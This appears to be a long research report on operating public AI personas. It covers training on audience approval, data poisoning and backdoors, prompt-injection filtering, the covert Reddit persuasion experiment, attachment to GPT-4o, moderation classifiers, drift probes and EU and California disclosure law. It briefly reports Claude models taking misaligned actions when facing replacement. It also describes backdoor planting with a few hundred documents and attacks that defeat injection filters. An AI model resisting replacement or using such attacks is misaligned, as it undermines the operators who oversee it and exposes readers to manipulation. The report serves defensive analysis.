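In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether popular social media posts make poor training text. They took two sets of posts from a million public Twitter posts. The "junk" set had short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and the control set had long posts with none. They trained four small models on equal amounts of each, then gave every model the same brief training in following instructions.

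Llama 3 8B answered 57.2% of a set of hard school science questions correctly after training on the junk posts, compared with 72.1% after training on the control posts. After the junk posts, it often answered without reasoning first. Its score on finding and using information in long texts was 71.0 after the junk posts and 89.7 after the control posts.

The results on personality are harder to interpret. On a test for psychopathic tendencies, the model scored 2.2 before the experiment, 75.7 after training on the junk posts, and 39.7 after training on the control posts. So about half of the increase after the junk posts came from training on tweets of any kind. The model also became more likely to follow harmful instructions after training on either set of posts, though the increase was much larger with the junk posts.

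When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, the gap on the science questions was 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 when they selected by length alone. But selecting short posts did more damage to safety than selecting popular ones. A persona's replies are nearly always short, so an operator who trained on them could get some of these effects even without selecting for popularity.

Further training only partly repaired the damaged model. The researchers trained it on 50,000 ordinary instructions, which contained 4.8 times as much text as the junk set, and it still scored 17.3 points below the original model on the science questions.

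In practice, a developer would mix a persona's posts with a lot of other material, and the proportion matters. When junk made up 20% of the mixture, the science score was 71.2%, almost the same as with no junk. The experiment is therefore evidence against training a small model mainly on viral posts. It is weaker evidence about a large model whose training data contains only a small proportion of them. The median Grok reply also had only 44 views, too few to meet the experiment's popularity threshold.

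Deliberately planted text may influence a model even if it makes up only a small part of the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted web text through the extraction and filtering steps that developers use to build training data, and finds that some of it survives. It cites an earlier experiment in which, regardless of the model's size, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. But changing a persona's character is a broader goal than making it respond oddly to a rare trigger, and could take many more documents.

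### Training for an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025) tested selection directly in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people, each of whom commented on both versions and chose a favourite. The researchers then trained each model on the versions most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments, and it usually won slightly more approval.

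Training made the models more popular with the simulated audience but, in most cases, less honest. The table shows the percentage of texts in which GPT-4o found each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen3, before and after | Llama 3.1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
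| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

The best-known figure from the paper, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's result in the last row. False posts rose from 17 to about 48 in every 1,000. Some of the falsehoods were small. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and the trained model's post said 80. In the same test, Llama became both more popular and more accurate, so winning approval doesn't always require falsehoods. The paper doesn't explain why the two models differed.

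The models were instructed to stay truthful, but the number of problems still rose in nine of the ten comparisons, so an operator shouldn't count on a line in the system prompt to cancel out what the training rewards. The evidence about real audiences is limited. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches by Llama, and the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The study did not include a similar test for social media posts, where readers can check a claim, argue about it or spread it because it made them angry.

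### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. ChatGPT once had an optional personality called "Nerdy", with a system prompt that asked for playful language. The case is the best record of a rewarded habit spreading through a widely used model, although the public did not vote on the model's responses.

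After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed until GPT-5.4, when the word became even more common. The Nerdy personality then accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion as with it.

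The habit probably spread further because OpenAI trains later models partly on the outputs of earlier ones. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of the creatures.

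If the ferry company ran a second account on the same model for accident notices, training the model to make Pip funnier could cause jokes to appear in the notices, even though no one rewarded jokes there. A slight increase in condescension would also have been much harder to trace to one reward than the goblins, which were easy to count.

### Several rounds of retraining

These experiments mostly cover one or two rounds of training, while a persona updated every three months will go through eight in two years. Ju and colleagues said they had not studied whether errors would build up over repeated rounds.

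A simple calculation shows how they could. Let *x* be the share of replies with some habit, and suppose such replies are *r* times as likely as others to survive selection. If the next model copies the surviving replies exactly, the new share is:

*x*′ = *rx* / (1 − *x* + *rx*)

If 1% of Pip's replies contained a joke about seagulls, and readers' likes made those replies twice as likely to be kept as training text for the next round, the share of replies with the joke would reach 14% after four rounds and 72% after eight. Han and colleagues found the same two-to-one ratio for hearts on messages with "bye". If half the training text in each round came instead from a fixed set of replies, with jokes in only 1% of them, the share would level off at about 7%. Keeping some of the original material in every round is therefore an easy precaution, though real models don't copy their training text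 this exactly.

The calculation also assumes that readers' tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption. In its mathematical framework, the model's outputs change what people like, people's preferences determine which outputs are kept, and the next model learns from those. Pip's readers might get tired of seagulls, which would slow the process, or come to expect them, which would speed it up. Other bots can also affect the process. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies several models that learn from one another's outputs, and finds that this can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of people's choices.

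Some traits can also pass from one model to the next without anyone selecting them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model can pick up sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users, from another model's answers on neutral subjects. If the same holds for a persona's own replies, training the next model on them could pass on the habit even after an operator deletes every flattering reply.

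User ratings aren't always the cause of a model's flattery, though OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025 made them an obvious explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through three families of open models and found that it arose mainly before any training on preferences, during the initial training on large amounts of text and the subsequent training on example answers chosen by developers. The researchers could trace it because the developers had published a copy of each model after every stage. An operator who keeps only the latest version of a persona couldn't tell whether its flattery came from audience feedback or was there from the start.

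## Studies of the audience: persuasion and attachment

This report has so far covered how the public influences the persona. The persona can also influence the public. It can change its readers' opinions, or readers can grow so fond of it that the operator has trouble changing it.

### The undisclosed accounts on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion by posting comments on the forum without disclosing that language models wrote them.

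The team's unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply. For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

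Personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those in the third condition 9%. The rate for human comments was about 3%. Guessing people's age and politics to personalise the comments therefore added little, if anything.

The comparison with humans is weaker, because the team randomised only the AI conditions. It also discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061, and the debates under the deleted posts may have gone differently. Careless human replies can't explain the whole gap, though, because the two better AI conditions also outscored about 96% or more of the experienced users, who had each earned at least 30 deltas. But users award deltas publicly, in a forum where people come to have their views challenged, and the draft reports no follow-up to see whether the new opinions lasted.

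Some of the comments relied on invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that called itself a male survivor of statutory rape, one that wrote "as a Black man" against Black Lives Matter, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments after Reddit let the moderators release them. The account claimed an identity in 42.9% of them. The draft doesn't compare these comments with the rest, so it can't show how much of the success came from lying. An openly artificial persona such as Pip couldn't use most of these claims.

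The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in late April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators objected that the team hadn't asked them first and had manipulated members rather than observing them. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the study's importance justified the breach. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), bioethicist Samia Hurst said that researchers can sometimes do without individual consent, but this team should have got the moderators' permission, much as researchers would ask a school before studying its pupils.

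404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that one of the team's prompts falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and at first declined to block publication. After Reddit announced legal demands, the researchers apologised, dropped their plan to publish and stopped using the data. The university later said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

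According to the draft, no user ever said they suspected that an AI had written the comments. Reddit, however, had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded’*.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A much larger experiment, this time with consent, found that covert persuasion had very little effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned participants to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them afterwards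 had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the estimated shift was 1 percentage point for the covert arguments and 21 for the conversation.

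One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. They could estimate the effect on the people it reached. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who got at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so if those conversations were the only route to a change of opinion, the effect on the people they reached was:

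0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. The passing mentions of basic income were also short, with a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Participants' trust in the chatbot rose slightly during the first four weeks, but the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that persuasion built up over time. Participants who trusted it more shifted more (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The covert group also rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased and was less willing to keep using it, so an operator who tried covert persuasion could lose users for almost no gain.

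The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. People on r/changemyview had asked for an argument, so their situation was closer to the open conversation. If Pip slipped remarks about port taxes into its answers about sailings, it would be more like the covert chatbot. A passenger who argued with Pip about port taxes would probably be easier to persuade than one who received such remarks, and other readers of the thread would fall somewhere in between. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found in British experiments that talking with an AI was 41% or 52% more persuasive than reading a fixed message from it, depending on the model. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later.

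A persona might raise money or collect signatures without changing many people's opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but that the effects on support and on signing were uncorrelated.

There is less evidence about accounts labelled as AI. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a small test in which one such account commented on YouTube videos about dieting and the "manosphere". YouTube removed many of the account's first comments. Some later comments drew likes and agreement, but one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. The test didn't measure users' opinions before and after they read the comments.

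### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the older model for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

GPT-4o was a general assistant without an assigned character, but some users had given it a name. "I lost Solace today," one wrote in a post quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Lai studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the backlash against the model's replacement, and found language of attachment or companionship in about 27% and dependence on the model for work in about 13%. Posts about losing the freedom to choose a model tended to present a private grievance as a demand for rights. An optional replacement might therefore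 have caused less anger than a forced one, though Lai's data show only a correlation.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag for eight months and collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, the most common reason, and 30.6% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about switching to something else. (GPT-4o mini did the classifying.)

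These samples included only people who had chosen to protest, so they can't show how common such feelings were. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day shortly before it retired the model. Even so, that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

### How bonds form and last

Attachment can form within weeks. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already used AI companions. By the third week, participants saw it much as they saw their own companions. People with no interest in AI companions might not warm to a new chatbot so quickly.

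*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The statistical models adjusted for people who dropped out, but the study was not an experiment, and loneliness may have led some people to use the service more. Not all the bonds lasted, since 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether by the second survey.

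These were private relationships, often with a character that remembered the user. A public persona usually offers much less, and most of Grok's users had called on it only once. Bonds are more likely among a small group of regulars, who are also the most likely to notice a change in the persona.

### Why attachment makes a persona harder to fix

People sometimes like a persona's faults. OpenAI said users had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The users and the plaintiffs may be describing the same behaviour, in which case no correction could satisfy both.

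A partial fix can also cause protest. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during an emotional or sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Wu found that changes of this kind, which included safety measures, were the main subject of 7.9% of the classifiable posts. Lai describes an earlier case, from 2023, in which the companion service Replika removed a single feature, erotic role play. Users said it was as if their companion had died.

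Withdrawing a persona may not remove it. Before GPT-4o's final retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that users were making their own substitutes. An operator can't correct these substitutes or attach a warning to them.

If Pip's regulars enjoyed its sarcasm, they would probably call a politer Pip a fake, and they could do so under every reply. The ferry company would hear far more from them than from the passengers Pip had insulted, who may have stopped asking it questions. So some of the evidence that a repair had gone wrong would come from people who never wanted the repair. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers this kind of attachment a safety problem in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose the model's retirement.

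### Should a model say "I" in public?

Some critics would forbid models to speak in the first person. Their best argument is that readers trust "I" more than they should when a model writes it. When somebody writes "I work at a shelter", readers assume the writer has seen what happens there, and the accounts on Reddit exploited that assumption. An openly artificial persona doesn't claim a human past, but phrases such as "I hope" still encourage readers to imagine somebody who hopes. Lai cites research in which human-like names, small talk and a stable character led people to treat software as a social partner. On this view, an operator that lets a persona talk about its feelings encourages bonds that the operator may later have to break.

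Anthropic defends giving a model a public outlet. It interviews models before retiring them, and Engadget's *Like so many other retirees, Claude Opus 3 now has a Substack* reports that Claude Opus 3 used its interview to ask to share its "musings, insights or creative works". This led to the newsletter Claude's Corner. Anthropic is uncertain whether models have welfare and describes its steps as precautionary. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company doesn't promise to do whatever a model asks, but thinks preferences are worth recording and considering when this takes few resources. If Opus 3 has no interests, Anthropic has lost very little by publishing some essays, but ignoring any interests it does have could be a real wrong.

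Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Giving models a recognised way to express preferences might make such behaviour less likely. A newsletter that starts after retirement comes too late to influence how its own author behaves when facing replacement, but later models may learn of it from their training data.

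The interview is the weak point in Anthropic's case. A model's training data includes many accounts of people retiring, and retired people commonly say they want to write essays. The model's request is therefore poor evidence of a preference, although Anthropic's argument needs only a small chance that it reflects one. The case for a total ban is also weak in one respect, because most of the harm on Reddit came from false claims about human lives. A rule against those claims would still let a model write "I think the ferry leaves at nine".

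Readers' reactions to the newsletter don't show how its use of the first person affects their feelings about the model. Reletter's *Claude's Corner* lists two unlabelled counts for each post, apparently likes and comments. The first essay had 1,099 and 388, and one published more than a month later had 383 and 137, a drop of about 65% in both. Curiosity about the launch probably explains part of the drop, and the first essay had more time to collect responses. The counts also don't distinguish affection from mockery. A better test would show similar readers the same essays with and without the first person, then ask how they felt about the model and its retirement.

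### Following the same readers

Few studies follow the same readers of a public AI account over months. Velez and colleagues tracked individuals for eight weeks of treatment, and the Character.AI survey followed up after a year, but both covered private chats. The #keep4o studies cover public posts, but they sampled posts by hashtag, so anyone who calmed down and stopped posting dropped out of the data.

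A better study would recruit readers before a persona launched, including those who read the threads without replying, and survey them every month. It would need to recruit extra regulars, because most people in a random sample would have encountered the persona only once or twice. It would also need to keep surveying people who stopped reading, since they may be the ones the persona had annoyed or misled.

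## Moderation: checking replies before and after they are published

The most cautious way to run a public persona is to have a person read everything before it is published. Anthropic chose this for Claude's Corner, the newsletter it gave the retired model Claude Opus 3 in February 2026, with a promise of weekly essays for "at least the next three months". Staff review each essay and post it by hand, but they don't edit it and have set a high bar for vetoing anything. They could stop a dangerous essay, but they would normally publish a dull or mistaken one.

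The design also limits what reaches the model. Opus 3 had asked to share its thoughts outside of answering people's questions, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention letting it read or answer comments. gu-log's *Anthropic Gave Retired Claude Opus 3 Its Own Substack* (2026), a blog post in the voice of a later Claude model, suggests that this might happen eventually, but gives no source. As long as readers' words stay out of the context, readers can't use them to manipulate the model. Some risk remains because Anthropic planned to try showing Opus 3 its past essays and giving it news. Past essays could lead it to repeat itself, as the radio hosts did, and a news page could contain an injected instruction. With one essay a week, staff have plenty of time to notice either problem.

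The newsletter may not have come out weekly as planned. About two months after the launch, when there should have been eight or nine issues, the newsletter directory Reletter listed only three, though it may have missed some. The promised three months ended in late May 2026, and neither the announcement nor the directory shows whether the essays continued.

An account that answers thousands of strangers can't work like this. Its operator has to combine weaker checks and accept that some bad replies will get past all of them.

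### Screening comments and limiting access

A harness can filter comments before the model reads them and drop those that look like attacks. Wrongly dropping a comment does little harm, because the passenger just gets no answer and can ask again. But the filter has to cover everything the model will read. About four in five requests to Grok came in existing threads, and in August 2026 the harmful text was apparently in users' profiles. A filter that checked only the comment addressed to Pip would have missed text in the rest of the thread and in profiles.

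Filters also do badly against people who study them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences. A false claim that contains no instruction, such as a plug for a nonexistent dating app, may give a filter nothing to detect. Screening can remove many crude attempts, but the operator should assume that some attacks will reach the model.

Limiting what a successful attack can do is more reliable. A reply account reads strangers' text and publishes its answers, so any private data in its context could always end up in a public reply. If Pip can look up sailing times but not bookings, no comment can make it reveal a passenger's phone number. When somebody wants a refund, Pip can link to a form, and ordinary code can check the booking. Freysa lost its prize money because the model that read the messages could also approve the transfer.

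Long-term memory needs similar limits, since a saved note can affect replies to other people for months. The ferry company could restrict each note to conversations with the person it came from, or have somebody read new notes before the harness uses them. None of these limits would stop Pip from insulting a passenger, because Pip needs no data or tools to do that.

### Thread limits and the persona description

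Microsoft limited Bing's chats to five turns because a model has more time to drift in a long thread, and persistent users have more chances to influence it. A similar limit on a public account would inconvenience few people, because the most common length of a Grok thread was three turns. But a user who reaches the limit can start a new thread, and the harness may then fetch the old posts again. To be effective, a limit has to cover how much of the thread the model reads as well as how often it replies.

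Supplying the persona description on every turn takes few resources and prevents the kind of sudden failure that affected the agent Paul. The harness can automatically check for the description and block any reply written without it. An operator that runs an open model could add activation capping, though this makes a character more like the default assistant.

The way the harness labels a thread can also affect the persona. If two models receive the same transcript with the same labels, one may treat the other's lines as its own. *SPASM* tests a simple remedy in which the harness stores each line under its speaker's name, then relabels the history before every reply so that the model's own lines are marked "self" and the other speaker's are marked "partner". Human annotators checked for "echoing", in which one speaker takes on the other's role. They found it in 9% to 82% of conversations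 with ordinary transcripts, depending on the pair of models, and in none with relabelled transcripts.

Relabelling also reduced drift on most measures, though DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about its character's motivation showed no reliable change. These were simulations with two speakers, each capped at 20 messages in the drift test, whereas a thread under a news story might have 30 speakers. The researchers suggest giving each speaker a separate label or grouping them all as "other", but they tested neither. Grouping would be simpler, but the model could be unable to tell which remarks came from the same persistent troll.

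### Classifiers and rare failures

Before the harness publishes a reply, a classifier (a program, often a small language model) can score how likely the reply is to break the operator's rules. The harness sends replies above a chosen score to a human reviewer and publishes the rest immediately.

Suppose Pip becomes famous and writes 5,000 replies a day, of which 5 are bad. That is 0.1%, close to the 0.09% of Grok replies that Migliarini and colleagues identified as toxic. The classifier catches 95% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On an average day:

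- It flags 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 bad replies.
- It flags 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50 good replies.
- It misses 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 bad replies.

Reviewers therefore see about 55 flags, of which about 5 are real, and Pip publishes one bad reply every four days, or about 90 a year. Most of the flags are false because good replies are so much more common than bad ones. If *b* is the share of replies that are bad, *s* the share of bad replies that the classifier catches and *f* the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged reply is really bad is:

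*P* = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With these numbers, 8.7% of flagged replies are actually bad. If bad replies became ten times rarer, that share would fall below 1% with the same classifier. Something similar happened in *SPASM*, where an AI judge reported echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations and human annotators rejected all of those reports.

The calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, but someone who has approved ten harmless replies in a row may well approve the eleventh without reading it closely. The table shows what happens if reviewers miss one in ten of the bad replies they see. It also includes a stricter setting, which catches 99% of bad replies and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The table assumes that each reply takes a minute to review.

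| Policy | Replies reviewed per day | Reviewing time per day | Bad replies published per day if reviewers miss none | If they miss one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | None | 5 | 5 |
| Classifier in the example | 55 | About 1 hour | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Stricter classifier | 255 | About 4 hours | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Review of every reply | 5,000 | About 83 hours | 0 | 0.50 |

With imperfect reviewers, reading all 5,000 replies is hardly better than using the stricter classifier, and it takes about 20 times as long. It could be worse, since reviewers probably miss a larger share of bad replies when one in a thousand is bad than when one in fifty is.

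The 95% figure is also likely to fall over time, as users copy whatever gets past the classifier. The classifier needs the whole thread as input, because even a reply like "yes, definitely" can be harmful, depending on the question it answers.

Failures also come in clusters. When xAI's harness restored the old instructions in July 2025, they affected every conversation the account had. If a similar fault made 500 of Pip's 5,000 daily replies bad, the classifier would miss 25 of them, but daily flags would rise from 55 to about 520. On a normal day, the count should vary by chance only between about 40 and 70. The harness could count flags every hour and stop publishing when there were far too many, whereas xAI waited for staff to investigate first.

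### Review by sample or by risk

Operators can also have people read some of the replies that the classifier passed. A random sample is a poor way to find individual failures. If reviewers read 100 of these replies every day, they would find a missed bad reply about once every 200 days. Random samples are much better for measuring common habits. If Pip had become sarcastic in 10% of its replies, a sample of 100 would contain about ten examples, and the operator could compare that number with last month's.

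Choosing which replies to check by risk is a better way to find serious mistakes. The ferry company might hold every reply about injuries, missing people or cancelled sailings until a member of staff approves it, and publish Pip's jokes about seagulls without review. However, the operator must predict which subjects are dangerous. Grok once answered a question about a baseball player's salary with talk of "white genocide", and nobody would have listed that subject as dangerous beforehand.

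Checks after publication can use information that didn't exist earlier, such as how many people have seen or reported a reply. Most Grok replies reach very few people, so sending every reply with more than 1,000 views to a reviewer might involve only a small share of them. Reviewers would then see the replies that could do the most damage, though only after 1,000 people had seen them. User reports help in a similar way, but groups can abuse them to get replies they dislike removed.

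### Drift probes in operation

Counting flags will not reveal a slow change in Pip's replies. If Pip went from five bad replies a day to ten, the average number of flags would rise from about 55 to 59, which is well within normal variation. Pip could also become colder or duller without breaking any rule.

Drift probes are designed to detect such changes. The operator saves the persona's answers before launch and later compares new answers with them, using the same cosine distance as *SPASM*.

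The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, pictured as arrows. It is 0 if the arrows point the same way, about 0.06 at an angle of 20 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees.

No single alarm threshold suits every system. In *SPASM*, the largest average improvement from relabelling was only 0.042, for GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotion, and a different embedding program would give different numbers. The operator therefore needs to measure how much the answers normally vary. It could ask each question 20 times on launch day and investigate when later scores fall well outside the spread of those first scores.

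The probes have to go through the live harness, with the current memory and system prompt, or they will test a clean copy of Pip instead of the one passengers talk to. The operator can ask them both in an empty thread and at the end of copies of real threads. If the answers have changed only in the copied threads, the conversation probably caused the change. If they have changed in both, the cause is more likely to be the memory, the prompt, the harness or the model. The harness should then discard the probes, because saving them to memory could affect later replies.

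Questions about the persona's identity are especially useful because ordinary conversation often doesn't show whether the model has lost the persona. The right answer to "When does the next ferry leave?" is the same whether the model is still Pip or has gone back to being a general assistant, but the answer to "Who are you, and what do you care about?" is different. *SPASM* cites earlier work in which models lost their identities but still conversed fluently. Another example is the agents in Fraile Navarro's study that chatted normally but called themselves Claude when asked.

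Fixed questions also remove some of the variation that comes from the people a persona talks to. *SPASM* measured the distance between conversations in which a model played the same character. For GPT-4o-mini, the average distance was 0.09 when it talked to another copy of itself and 0.34 when it talked to DeepSeek-V3.2. An operator who compared Pip's everyday replies from June and December might therefore be measuring a change in the passengers rather than in Pip.

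Identity questions can miss bad behavior, however, because a model can correctly recite its name and description from the system prompt while it insults people in other threads. The probe set should therefore also include situations, such as a rude passenger who has missed the last boat. Embeddings can also miss changes in tone, so somebody should read the answers from time to time. The operator should keep the old baseline when it deliberately changes the persona and records a new one. Otherwise Pip could change a little from one baseline to the next and become a different character without setting off an alarm.

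### Legal duties in December 2026

In the European Union, the operator's main new duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list "AI bots on social networks and media" among the covered systems. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

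This duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The ferry company would probably count as Pip's provider even if it rented the underlying model. Providers outside the EU are covered if people in the EU use the system's output, and an open-source licence does not exempt them.

Everyone must be able to learn that Pip is an AI by the time they first interact with it. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". A label beside the name on every reply would be safer than a line in Pip's profile, which might not be enough because people can read and answer a reply without opening the profile. The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits this to cases with "almost no doubt left" and rules it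 out for systems open to a general public that includes children and other vulnerable people.

The persona must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. An operator therefore can't instruct Pip to insist that it is a human deckhand. "Are you a real person?" is a good drift probe because a wrong answer could put the company in breach of the law. The Commission also expects periodic reminders where users might form an emotional attachment, as some of Pip's regulars could.

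The duty to disclose still applies when staff are merely able to step in. The exception is for replies that a person has properly reviewed and personally sent as the main party to the conversation.

Under a separate duty, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's examples include an AI-generated storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile. A post by Pip about a storm closing the harbour would probably be treated the same way.

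This exception applies only if the reviewer knows the subject, examines the substance and at least checks the facts. An automated check doesn't count, and neither does quick approval by a person. In the example above, the roughly 4,945 replies a day that the classifier passes would not qualify, and the others might not either if a person looks at each for only one minute. If an AI substantially rewrites a text after a person has approved it, the exception no longer applies.

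Providers must also add a machine-readable mark to AI-generated text. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office is responsible for systems built into very large platforms, which should include Grok on X. From 2 December 2026, personas that make images are also subject to bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, according to a notice reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

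California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The law, *CA SB243*, requires operators to publish their procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to crisis services. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them that they are talking to an AI and, during continuing conversations, suggest a break at least every three hours. Operators must also report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

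A ferry company's reply account is unlikely to be a companion chatbot, but a persona that builds continuing relationships with its regulars might be. A public account would also need to be careful about how it refers users to a crisis line, because if it posted the number in a reply, everyone in the thread would learn that the user was in trouble.

### The cost of reading everything

Reviewing all of Pip's replies would take about 83 hours a day, or more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. Larger accounts would need far more reviewers. Renault and colleagues' figures imply roughly 90,000 interactions a day with Grok and Perplexity's bot on X in 2025. Spending a minute reviewing each one would take about 190 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

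Review also slows replies. Grok typically answers in under three minutes, while a reply held for the morning shift may arrive after the conversation has ended. The operator could hire night reviewers too, but passengers would still wait whenever the queue was long.

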